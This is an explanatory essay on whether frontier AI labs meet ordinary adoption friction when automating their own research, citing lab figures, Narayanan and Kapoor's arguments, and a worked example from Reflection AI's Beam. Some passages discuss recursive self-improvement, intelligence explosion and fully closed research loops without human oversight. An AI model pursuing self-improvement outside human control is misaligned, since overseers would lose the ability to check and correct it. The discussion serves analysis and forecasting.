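# Do AI labs face ordinary adoption problems when they automate their own research?

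## How a frontier lab does research and what adopting AI means there

A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These are mostly language models, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training runs the program over huge amounts of text and code and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. The labs' research looks for better ways to do this, and until a few years ago people did nearly all of it. The labs now give a growing share of the work to their own models, usually as AI agents, which are models that take many steps by themselves, such as editing files, running programs and reading the results.

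Recursive self-improvement refers to AI systems helping to build more capable successors. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human involvement, and says it has not reached that point.

How quickly any lab moves in that direction depends on what its models can do and on organizational friction, which is anything in how an organization works, as opposed to what the tool can do, that delays or reduces the benefit of a new technology. Organizations usually wait a good while for that benefit because their people have to learn the technology, check what it produces, connect it to older systems and rearrange jobs around it. It is easier to ask whether AI labs face the same friction when they automate their own research once it is clear what that research consists of.

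### One idea's way through a lab

The leading labs publish little about how they decide what goes into a model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a fuller account of these decisions for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model that anyone may download. Beam trails the strongest open models on most coding tests, so Reflection AI is somewhat behind the frontier. But it tests at small scale before testing at large scale, which is also standard practice at the leading labs, according to Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a set of interviews with five current and former researchers from those labs.

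The Beam team, for example, changed how its model learns to divide work among its parts. Most layers of the model contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to eight of them. If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, the others are underused, so a correction during training pushes it towards an even spread. The standard method keeps this correction equally strong throughout training. The team suspected that this does harm late in training, when the spread has already settled, and proposed letting the correction fade to zero.

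*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop with lab staff and outside experts, describes two main technical roles at the labs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which to prioritize. Research engineers write the code, monitor the runs and fix what breaks. The roles overlap a good deal. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers about their work. Their descriptions suggest that having ideas is vital but quick, and that choosing among them is harder. People in the field call this skill research taste, meaning judgment about which problems matter, which experiments to run and which results to believe.

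An engineer then writes the code, which means finding the right place in a large shared codebase, changing the rule and making sure that nothing else has changed. The formula for the fading push fits on one line, but other ideas take far longer to implement. One of Owen's interviewees had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, a method in which the model uses only part of its input at a time. This step mostly takes working hours, and all eight researchers remarked on how many of them go into engineering and debugging.

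Next the experiment needs computing time on GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic of training. One of Forethought's interviewees described a backlog of experiments. At Reflection AI, a scheduling program uses queues and quotas to rank all jobs by priority, and it stops or moves lower-ranked jobs when a higher one needs the machines, but people set the quotas. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI reassessed its computing budget every quarter. The company had publicly promised a safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured at the time, but according to Fortune the team received far less.

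The first experiments are small. Reflection AI uses a "ladder" of models that runs from about 300 million active parameters (those used to process a given token) to 6 billion, with the full model's 23 billion at the top. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a guide to planning such tests, gives the rule of thumb that training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Reflection AI keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters the same on every rung, so doubling the model quadruples the compute, and a test at 6 billion parameters takes about 144 times as much as one at half a billion. Rungs below half a billion need even less compute, but the team found that they gave little signal.

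A fair test also holds everything else constant. *ArchSpace* (2026), a framework for comparing model designs, requires the new design and its baseline to share the same training data, way of splitting text into tokens and validation data. Reflection AI also had to account for repeated data. The full run would go over some of its data many times, but a small model trains on less text, so it would repeat little of the same data and the test would not show the effect of repetition. The team shrank the small models' data in proportion, so that they repeated it about as often as Beam would.

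When the run ends, someone has to interpret it. The main measure is loss, which is how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. A slightly lower loss is hard to value by itself, so Reflection AI converts it into computation saved. From the baseline models on the ladder the team fits a curve,

L = a·C^b + c,

where L is the loss, C is the amount of training computation, b is negative, and c is the floor that the loss approaches. Read backwards, the curve gives the computation that the old recipe would have needed to reach the new loss. Dividing this by the computation that the experiment really used gives the compute efficiency:

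CE = ((L − c)/a)^(1/b) / C

A value of 1.10 means that the old recipe would have needed 10 percent more computation to do as well. Results vary slightly between runs of the same recipe, and the team found that it could not tell a difference of less than 5 percent from noise. To be accepted, a change also had to produce a consistent gain across rungs, keep training stable and not lower scores on tests of practical ability.

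The formula doesn't explain why an experiment failed. A bad idea and a good idea with a mistake in the code can produce the same disappointing number. One of Owen's interviewees worried that when an agent reports that a method failed, it would be unclear whether the method doesn't work or the agent made a mistake. Forethought's researchers used the word "bug" more broadly, to include a flawless experiment on a misguided question, a problem nobody notices until the results are in.

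Ideas that work on small models are then tested on larger ones. From time to time, Reflection AI trained the next-largest model with many proposed changes at once, because changes that help separately can interfere with one another. If the result matched the projection, it became the new baseline. *ArchSpace* has a comparable second phase, which trains models of a billion parameters on more than 150 billion tokens to see whether a gain lasts. Testing only on small models can also lead a lab to discard methods that work only on larger ones. One researcher told Forethought that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, may do nothing for a model as small as GPT-2 although it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. *Small-Scale Experiments* recommends doing many runs on small models and using most of the computing power for a few runs near full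 size.

The last step is the decision about the main training run, which the people leading that run and management usually make. Beam's main run included the fading push, and by the end of training the busiest expert in a layer carried on average only 4 percent more than an even share. The run used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, or about 3.2 million GPU-hours. An overlooked error at this stage wastes far more computing time than it would have on the ladder. Engineers monitored the run in shifts and kept a shared logbook of failures.

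### From invention to diffusion

Labs can use AI at any point in this cycle. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a range that starts with a model suggesting hypotheses and ends with teams of artificial researchers doing everything from the idea to the analysis. A lab may not rely on a model for a step until some time after the model becomes able to do it.

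The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects, as it did for electricity. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, which can be illustrated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Invention is the development of new methods, here language models that can write working programs. Innovation turns the method into a product people can use, as Anthropic did when it launched Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025. Adoption begins when an engineer, a team or a company decides to use the product, and it continues until their work depends on it. Diffusion is the spread of the tool through an organization or an economy, along with the changes in procedures and structure that support it. In slides also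 titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan lists learning curves, safety, organizational change, and laws and norms as the speed limits on diffusion.

A bank that buys Claude Code joins this sequence at adoption. Anthropic is involved from the start, because its staff train the model, build the tool and then use it to work on the next model. Toner and colleagues note that researchers at frontier labs often get a new model before the public does. Diffusion still has to happen inside the lab, though, one team after another.

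### Having a tool and depending on it

"We use AI" can describe very different situations. If the lab has only provided access, the engineer who has to write the fading push has the tool installed but may never open it. With frequent use, the engineer asks it many times a day to explain a function or draft a test, and reads and corrects every answer. The engineer is still responsible for the task and may finish it sooner.

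Delegation means handing the task itself to an agent, with or without checking the result. The instruction might be to implement the change, test it on the three lowest rungs and report the compute efficiency. *The 4Ds* (Dakan and Feller, 2025), a teaching sheet produced with Anthropic, uses the word more broadly, for any decision about which work goes to a person, to AI or to both. For a while, delegating a whole task wasn't possible with the available tools. In Anthropic's account of its own history, people in 2023 and 2024 copied short snippets from a chatbot into a text editor. Agents that could edit files came next, followed by agents that could also run the code and work for hours.

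Reorganization changes more than any single task. A lab might give agents their own quota in the GPU queue, have reviewers examine a sample of results instead of every line, or ask each engineer to oversee a dozen experiments at once. These changes require complementary investment, which is spending on the systems, skills and procedures that a new technology needs before it yields much.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) catalogues more than sixty tasks that make up a lab's research and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The line between use and delegation might fall between 3 and 4. At 3, the AI does large chunks under close direction and a person combines them. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves, which is delegation in the ordinary sense.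 The scale doesn't measure reorganization, because it rates each task separately. A lab could earn a 4 for coding and still send every change through a review process designed for code written by people.

### Where friction can enter the cycle

Verification means establishing that code, an experiment or a conclusion is correct before relying on it. The fading push needs it after the engineer or agent has written the code, and again when somebody must decide whether to believe the results. Chan and colleagues suggest that human work could shift towards verification as AI takes over more of the research cycle.

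Trust matters earlier, when a researcher decides whether to give a task to an agent. It matters again before the main run, when the lab must decide how much computing to commit to a result that an agent produced. A lab that trusts agents too little leaves a capable tool unused, while too much trust lets mistakes pass from small experiments into larger ones.

Infrastructure matters most in the middle of the cycle, when someone writes the code, requests GPUs and launches the run. An engineer who doesn't understand an old setting can ask the colleague who chose it. But an agent needs agent-legible infrastructure, meaning code, data, documentation and computing systems that it can find, understand, use and test without asking a person.

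Workflow friction occurs mostly between steps, in handovers from scientists to engineers, waits for reviewers and quarterly arguments over computing budgets. A lab's size affects the whole cycle, because each additional team has to change how it works, and other teams have built their own work around its habits.

Waiting for a training run to finish is not organizational friction, because changing a lab's procedures doesn't make its GPUs calculate faster. A shortage of chips isn't friction either, although allocating them inefficiently is. Forethought's interviewees expected computing power to be the main constraint even on a fully automated lab.

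The effect of a friction depends on which part of the research process it slows, because speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts limit the overall speed. Toner and colleagues apply this principle, known in computer science as Amdahl's law, to research. If coding takes half of a project's time and an agent makes it instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as before.

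All of these frictions also occur outside AI research. A hospital that buys software to read scans has to check the readings, persuade radiologists to rely on them, connect the software to patient records, and decide who now reads what, all across departments with their own routines. A bank that gives its programmers a coding agent has similar work to do. So does a lab, but its staff built the tool and know its weaknesses. The question is whether these frictions slow a lab as they slow the hospital and the bank.

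## The case that labs are ordinary adopters and the case that they are not

Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology view is that a lab is an organization like any other, and how fast it can change limits what it gains from AI. The early-adopter view is that labs take up AI so much faster than other organizations that ordinary delays are a poor guide to how long labs will take. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues this second view most plainly. Neither side has published its argument about labs as a list of steps, but both arguments are easier to test in that form.

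### The normal-technology argument

1. A technology has its effects when people use it, not when someone invents it.
2. Using it well takes new skills, procedures and structures, which organizations acquire slowly.
3. Improving the technology doesn't remove the need for these changes.
4. A frontier lab needs them too before its models can speed up its research.
5. So a lab's research speeds up more slowly than its models improve.

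The first three steps are the general thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call it a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological, but they were writing about the whole economy. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes their original paper as saying that the argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. The steps about labs therefore need separate support, since a reader can accept the thesis for hospitals and banks and still expect the labs to move much faster.

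The usual evidence that organizations change slowly is the electrification of American factories, a case that the economic historian Paul David made famous and Narayanan also uses in his slides. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shaft. This brought almost no measurable gain, according to Buteau's summary of David in *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. The gain came when each machine got its own small motor. Without the shaft, factories could be light, single-story buildings with the machines in the order of the work. The dynamo dates from the 1870s, and factories took nearly half a century to reorganize around it, as DeLong notes in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*.

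A lab that gives every engineer an agent but keeps its review process, GPU queue and quarterly budget is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old drive shaft. That is a good comparison, but the half century factories took to change is a poor guide to how long a lab will take. It describes a whole industry, including owners who had good reason to wait until their old buildings wore out, while a lab can rearrange its code without altering a building. Some historical delays also weren't organizational. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam came only after 1830 because the first sectors to use it were such a small part of the economy. That explains a national average, not how fast one firm can change. The paper also notes that the gains from computing came much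 faster than those from early steam.

The dynamo may be the wrong comparison. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether generative AI is more like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until the market was saturated. The dynamo kept producing gains as industries reorganized around it, and the microscope made further discoveries easier. They regard AI's effect on innovation as a crucial open question. A lab that automates its research hopes AI will work like the microscope. It would still have to reorganize, but unlike a factory owner installing electric motors, it could use the gains to build its next model.

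The claim that better technology doesn't remove the need for organizational change is weaker for labs than for other adopters. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't design a new factory, an AI agent can write missing documentation, build tests and untangle old code, so a more capable agent may do part of the reorganizing itself. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits lie outside the models. Narayanan's keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), gives the example of clinical trials, which can require thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. Labs face few limits of that kind, though they still need chips, data and time for runs to finish. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly separates faster improvement of the models from wider effects on society. Its author suspects that better capabilities will remove the barriers to those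 wider effects less easily than people assume, which leaves open how quickly the models themselves will improve.

Whether a lab needs the same changes as other firms depends on what its people spend their time on. Narayanan divides software work into three layers: deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering something that people can answer for. Execution was perhaps a third of the work before AI, and it is the only layer that AI compresses. By Amdahl's law, making a fraction p of the work instantaneous speeds up the whole by a factor of

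1 / (1 − p)

With p at one third, the formula gives a factor of 1.5. If execution took four fifths of research effort, it would give a factor of 5. In a lab, deciding includes choosing which idea gets GPUs, and delivering includes convincing the people in charge of the main training run that a result is real. Narayanan adds that deciding and delivering arguably grow as execution shrinks, which would lower both figures.

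### From delegated tasks to an intelligence explosion

Narayanan applied the argument to labs most directly in a September 2026 Substack note, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its work had reached each of several levels of automation. Some readers saw the chart as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve one another faster and faster. Narayanan replied that delegating tasks isn't the same as automating them, and that neither amounts to automating a process, making faster progress, achieving recursive self-improvement or setting off an intelligence explosion. The diminishing boost from Reflection AI's Beam model can illustrate each of these differences.

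An engineer who asks an agent to write code, then reads every line and reruns the tests, has delegated the task but not automated it. In a survey of its own staff, Anthropic found that people used Claude in about 60 percent of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 percent. The survey predates the current models, so the numbers will have changed. The gap still matters because checking can take up much of the time that delegation saves.

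If the agent writes the code reliably and nobody needs to read it, the lab has automated a task, but somebody still has to choose the idea, get GPU time, interpret the results and argue for a place in the main run. The Decoder reports that human code review became the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Narayanan expects people to keep the "interstitial tasks", the essential work between tasks that is hard to specify. In a lab this might mean noticing that two teams' results contradict each other, or deciding that a strange loss curve deserves another week. He predicts that even automating every task in most cognitive jobs would cause no sudden break. But he also says that people can hand over anything they understand well enough to specify, and labs keep learning to specify more. The claim that some of this work will always remain is a forecast that the note doesn't establish.

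A lab could go further and let agents run the whole small-scale process, trying hundreds of variations of the fading push and testing the best ones at larger scales. That might not speed up progress much, because many of the gains would be too small to tell from noise and others might cancel out. Narayanan describes what he calls the production-progress paradox, in which individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He thinks AI makes this worse because people who use similar models end up with similar ideas, although he suspects it is too early to tell whether this effect will hurt the labs. The independent evaluator METR has tried to measure whether Anthropic's progress has sped up.

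Progress can also speed up because people work faster with better tools, without any system improving itself. *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) forecasts a year or more of rapid progress, partly thanks to coding assistants, but leaves open whether models can then keep accelerating progress on their own. It is also unclear what would count as recursive self-improvement. In his keynote, Narayanan describes two very different things a company might mean if it said its AI had built its own successor. At one extreme, a model suggests many small changes, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work. Narayanan compares this to methods that have existed for years, and an automated search that came up with the fading push would fit the description. At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people around the world whose ideas go into AI systems.

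Even a system that built its successor without human help might not set off an explosion, because each generation could find further improvements harder to make. If every generation added half as much as the one before, all the later generations together would add no more than the first. An explosion requires each generation to speed up research more than the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down.

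Given Narayanan's distinctions, a lab can't cite a high share of delegated work as proof that its research is going faster. But the distinctions don't measure how far apart the stages are, and a lab might pass through several of them in a year or two. The distinctions also don't show that organizational friction causes the gaps between stages. A shortage of GPUs or good ideas could slow progress even in a perfectly organized lab.

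### What Narayanan and Kapoor now concede

In their original paper, Narayanan and Kapoor allowed that AI might speed up the development of new methods without limit, but they thought automation was more likely to increase gradually than to take off at a single moment. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they wrote that recursive self-improvement was not a crux for them. They argued that the field was nowhere close to it and that external bottlenecks would stop it from leading to superintelligence anyway.

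In July 2026 Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He called it achievable in the lab but wasn't very worried about it. In the September note he wrote that the balance between human and machine agency can break when the loop is fully closed, and he suggested a fully closed loop as a target for regulation. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) then announced, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a research organization whose work will include measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement, which they say they take seriously. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still expect human and organizational change to set the pace for society.

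Their forecast for the economy has hardly changed, but the labs now matter more to it. In 2025 the speed of research inside a lab was mostly irrelevant, but by late 2026 the lab was where an exception to the framework could begin.

Narayanan had also said in advance what evidence would substantially change his views. In a 2025 conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra asked him what he would think if outsiders could see into the AI companies and found AI systems working at the level of team leads, handling procurement and moving significant sums of money. He said this would be very strong evidence. The test is how much authority a lab gives its systems, so a lab where AI writes all the code but people make every decision would not meet it.

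### The early-adopter argument

1. The fastest adopters determine how soon AI speeds up AI research. The average ones don't matter.
2. Other organizations adopt AI slowly because they have inexperienced users, late access, high costs, strict regulation, little pressure to change or work tied to the physical world.
3. Labs largely escape these problems.
4. Most AI research is work that models can do now or will be able to do soon.
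5. So labs turn better models into faster research with little delay.

The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive actors set the speed of adoption. That first step is sound, because its forecast only requires a few labs to move fast. A cautious hospital delays the use of AI in medicine, but it doesn't delay research at OpenAI. The project's evidence from other fields is less persuasive. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their institutions' involvement. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look over a treatment plan has started using a tool, but the hospital works as it did before. Narayanan makes the same point about the general public in his slides: about 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

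In *Automating AI Research*, published in May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues that models can do most AI research. He puts the chance of AI research and development without human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent. He argues that radical ideas are rare and that researchers mostly scale up a system that works, see what breaks and fix it. Much of this, he says, is tedious engineering that AI already does well. He cites a test in which models try to make a small training program run faster. Anthropic's best result rose from a 2.9-fold speedup in May 2025 to a 52-fold speedup in April 2026, while a person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. On another test, in which agents fine-tune small models, the best results were 25 to 28 percent, compared with 51 percent for the human-made versions. Clark concedes that he doesn't yet know how much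 of research, as opposed to engineering, AI can automate.

In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball (2026), who writes on AI policy, sets out what a reader must accept to expect substantial automation soon. He assumes that AI research consists largely of optimizing software, designing and running experiments and building interfaces, and that much of this is software engineering. He also assumes that models are reaching high levels of human competence, and that lab leaders and staff are sincere about their plans and truthful about how much code AI writes. These assumptions are reasonable, but they concern what the work is and whether models can do it, not whether an organization can absorb the results.

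Kapoor and colleagues doubt that competence at engineering extends to research as a whole. They see a growing gap between tasks whose success is easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. Clark could reply that a lab needs many small improvements more than publishable papers. That reply is fair for work like the fading push, which a lab can judge by a compute-efficiency score, but less so for choosing what to work on next.

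### Whether the labs' advantages remove friction

A bank that finds a fault in its coding agent has to report it to the vendor and hope for a better version. A researcher in a lab can tell the people who train the model, and may be one of them. Labs that build their own tools avoid the slow exchange between customer and vendor, but their staff still need time to learn the tools, though less of it. Narayanan, who leads a team that evaluates AI agents, still spends about ten hours a week learning new topics and trying new ways of working. Researchers also can't tell whether the code a model has just written is correct only from knowing how the model was trained.

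Labs don't have to wait for a model's public release, but they still have to gain experience with it. Clark says delegation depends on confidence in someone's skill and confidence that they will work independently in line with your intentions. A new model may deserve both, but its first users have the least evidence that it does. Narayanan's team measured the reliability of models from three frontier companies, including whether they gave consistent results and could detect their own failures. Over roughly two years, the models' accuracy rose dramatically, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Labs may therefore get new abilities months before their customers, yet wait just as long for a model they can leave unsupervised.

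Cheap computing is a less clear advantage. A lab can run its own models at cost, but the chips that run its agents could also run experiments or serve paying customers. Ball expects that if computing power stays scarce, dividing it among research directions will remain a matter of bureaucracy and internal politics, which he thinks is much harder to automate than coding. Cheap agents could make the competition for chips worse by letting each team propose more experiments. But agents might also use the chips better. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay that examines the normal-technology view, describes a scenario in which automated researchers watch every training experiment and stop the weak ones early. To benefit, a lab would have to let agents cancel experiments that people had requested, and organizations find such changes in authority difficult.

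The AI Futures Project describes labs as "not heavily regulated", in contrast to fields such as medicine, where a regulator may have to approve a device before a hospital can use it. A lab needs no such approval to use an agent on its own code, which removes a real delay. Labs still have internal checks, because a mistake in the main training run is expensive. A lab may also choose to limit its own automation. In a passage that Narayanan quotes, OpenAI says nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe.

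Competition gives labs a strong reason to put up with disruption. OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and Clark mentions a startup that raised $500 million to automate AI research. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that aggressive early adopters could outcompete more cautious organizations. But competitive pressure doesn't make a change easier to carry out. Factory owners had competitors too, and they still had to work out what an electric factory should look like. A lab in a hurry may also check less, and it can later lose the time it saved to bugs in a larger run.

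Labs' strongest advantage is that their work is already digital. They don't have to rebuild a factory, and an agent can copy an experiment, change it and run it again. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which took about two decades to develop because they had to learn on real roads. AI research falls between the two. An agent can repeat a small experiment almost as freely as AlphaZero repeated games, but large runs take weeks, and no score fully captures whether a model will be useful. Digital work also isn't necessarily well documented. *Lab vs. Life* notes that much of what an organization knows about how it does things exists only in people's heads.

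Labs avoid delays that would hold up a bank or hospital for months or years, but they still have to check results and decide who gets the chips. Whether these remaining frictions matter depends on how much the faster work is worth. Ball reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said labs make their models about four times more efficient each year, which Ball writes as 400 percent. Ball imagines that automated researchers might raise this figure to only 480 percent, to 800 percent or, though he thinks this unlikely, to 4,000 percent. The same degree of adoption could produce any of these figures, depending on how many improvements people have missed. A modest speedup would therefore not prove that a lab had trouble reorganizing.

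### What each view predicts

Both views imply that labs will use AI heavily, so usage figures can't show which is right. The views differ most clearly on what happens to checking and authority as the models improve. The table lists what supporters of each view should expect to see in labs.

| | If labs are ordinary adopters | If labs are exceptional adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | It rises quickly, but full delegation lags well behind. | It rises quickly, and full delegation follows within months of a better model. |
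| Checking | People spend a growing share of their time on review, and it limits output. | AI does most of the checking, and people look only at samples or at major decisions. |
| Reorganization | Teams keep their old review, budget and approval procedures for years and change them piecemeal. | Labs redesign procedures with each generation of models and give agents authority over experiments and computing power. |
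| Pace of progress | It increases much less than output per researcher does. | It increases soon after models improve, until computing power or a lack of new ideas limits it. |

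## How far AI use has gone inside the labs

The labs' own figures leave little doubt that they use AI heavily, but it is harder to say how much of the work AI has taken on. Some figures are employees' estimates of their own AI use, while others count lines of code, the hours agents run, or the research AI leads. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which decide what to measure and publish. Google DeepMind's October 2026 report mainly addresses whether AI has sped up its progress, which is a separate question.

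### What Anthropic's staff said in 2025

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them, and 200,000 transcripts of staff working with Claude Code. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59 percent of their daily work, up from 28 percent a year earlier. Fifty-five percent used it every day to fix errors in code, 42 percent to understand existing code and 37 percent to build new features. They usually stayed involved and checked what Claude produced rather than delegating the work to it.

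Of the 132 respondents, 68 answered a post in the company's Slack channels. The survey team also messaged 207 people across 20 teams, and 64 of them, just under a third, replied. Anthropic acknowledges that people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to answer. The responses weren't anonymous, so employees may have described their employer's product too favorably. The 28 percent figure is the less reliable of the two because respondents had to remember how much they had used Claude a year before.

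METR (2026) raised similar objections to another survey of Anthropic staff, which the company cited in its February 2026 risk report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people are poor at giving calibrated answers to them. These faults would also weaken an estimate of how much people use a tool.

The transcripts record use directly, without relying on anyone's memory. The longest run of actions, such as file edits or commands, that Claude Code took without human input averaged 9.8 per transcript in February 2025 and 21.2 in August. Over the same period, the average number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The share of transcripts involving new features rose from 14 to 37 percent, and the share involving code design or planning rose from 1 to 10 percent. Staff were therefore handing over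 longer and harder pieces of work. But the transcripts can't confirm that use doubled, because Anthropic's sampling method showed only changes in the mix of tasks, not the total amount of work.

Use also varied by team. More than half of the pre-training team's use was for building new features, much of it to run extra experiments. Almost half of the security team's use was for understanding code. Non-technical employees mostly asked for help with things that had stopped working.

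Claude's share of work can also rise because people are doing more work. Respondents estimated that they wouldn't have done 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. This extra work included data dashboards, documentation and experiments that were too tedious to do by hand. Since Claude assisted with 59 percent of their work, the estimate implies that about 16 percent of everything they did was new. By the same estimate, Claude had a part in roughly half of the work they would have done anyway, somewhat less than the headline figure.

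### How much code Claude writes

Before Claude Code launched in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 percent, according to Anthropic. The company counts the lines merged to production that it can trace to Claude. Its tracking misses some of Claude's work, and the remaining lines include files that other programs generated automatically, so humans probably wrote well under 20 percent of the code.

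Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a higher figure, 90 percent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. In research, an engineer may write code for one experiment and then throw it away. Some employees interviewed in 2025 said they gave such coding straight to Claude. The production figure may therefore understate how much of the code in day-to-day research comes from AI.

The quantity of code has risen too. The number of lines each engineer merged per day stayed about the same from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work on their own for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because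 lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Together, these two figures suggest that the code not credited to Claude has also grown. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and now merges 800. If Claude wrote 80 percent of them, the other 160 are still more than the engineer's whole output in 2024. Engineers are hardly typing more than they used to, and one Anthropic employee hadn't written any code for about five months. Those 160 lines are probably mostly generated files and work by Claude that the tracking missed.

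The example also shows that most of Claude's code adds to the engineers' old work rather than replacing four fifths of it. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic cites them as an example of work that otherwise wouldn't have happened.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI writes 90 percent of the code, not ten times as productive as their remaining tenth might suggest, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value. One reader of its blog questioned this, assuming that the 90 percent covers only code that engineers commit to the relevant repositories. That restriction excludes discarded drafts, but engineers can still merge code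 of little value, such as a dashboard that hardly anyone opens, and each line of it counts as much as a line of a useful tool.

The increase is much smaller when measured in pull requests, the sets of changes that engineers submit for merging. When Anthropic adopted Claude Code across its engineering organization, merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67 percent. That figure dates from 2025 and the eightfold increase from 2026, so part of the gap is real growth. Part may also come from the choice of unit, since a pull request can contain anywhere from ten lines to ten thousand.

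### From collaborating to leading

Code is only one part of research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three broader measures: how much of AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides its computing power. Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5 for the first.

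*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, 2026), a Reuters article, reports that AI collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of Anthropic's research work in August 2026. Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from 1 percent in March, and did none of the research fully autonomously. These shares add up to more than 100 percent, so the larger one must include at least some of the work that Claude led. If it includes all of it, people still led roughly two thirds of the research with Claude's help.

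The three descriptions appear to correspond to the upper end of Epoch AI's scale. In the test of Beam's fading correction, for example, Claude collaborates if an engineer asks it for the code, then the test runs, then the charts, and the engineer puts them together. Claude leads if the engineer asks whether the change helps, and Claude plans and carries out most of the work while the engineer supervises and approves. At the top level, the engineer would have little or no part in the work.

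A task can't reach that level while a person has to supervise it and approve the result, however well Claude performs. The zero therefore reflects Anthropic's procedures as well as Claude's abilities. Both affected an April 2026 project that Anthropic describes as its first demonstration of Claude running open-ended research from start to finish. Claude-powered agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings over a total of 800 hours. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic also says that Claude remains much weaker than people at choosing goals.

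The increase from 1 to 26 percent in five months may make the change in people's work look more sudden than it was. Claude can get steadily better at a task for months while an engineer still directs every stage. The task counts as led by Claude only once the engineer hands over the whole request, and engineers could start doing that for many tasks at about the same time. The percentage also doesn't show which tasks they have handed over. Watching a training run for errors and choosing the next line of research call for very different amounts of judgment.

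Soni reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Anthropic rates its own work for now, but it plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data so they can monitor the figures.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a livestream that the company was on track to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. He expected a fully automated researcher to follow in 2028, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (Bellan, 2025).

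On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its first goal, an AI research intern. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI met the goal according to its own metrics. The company now hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

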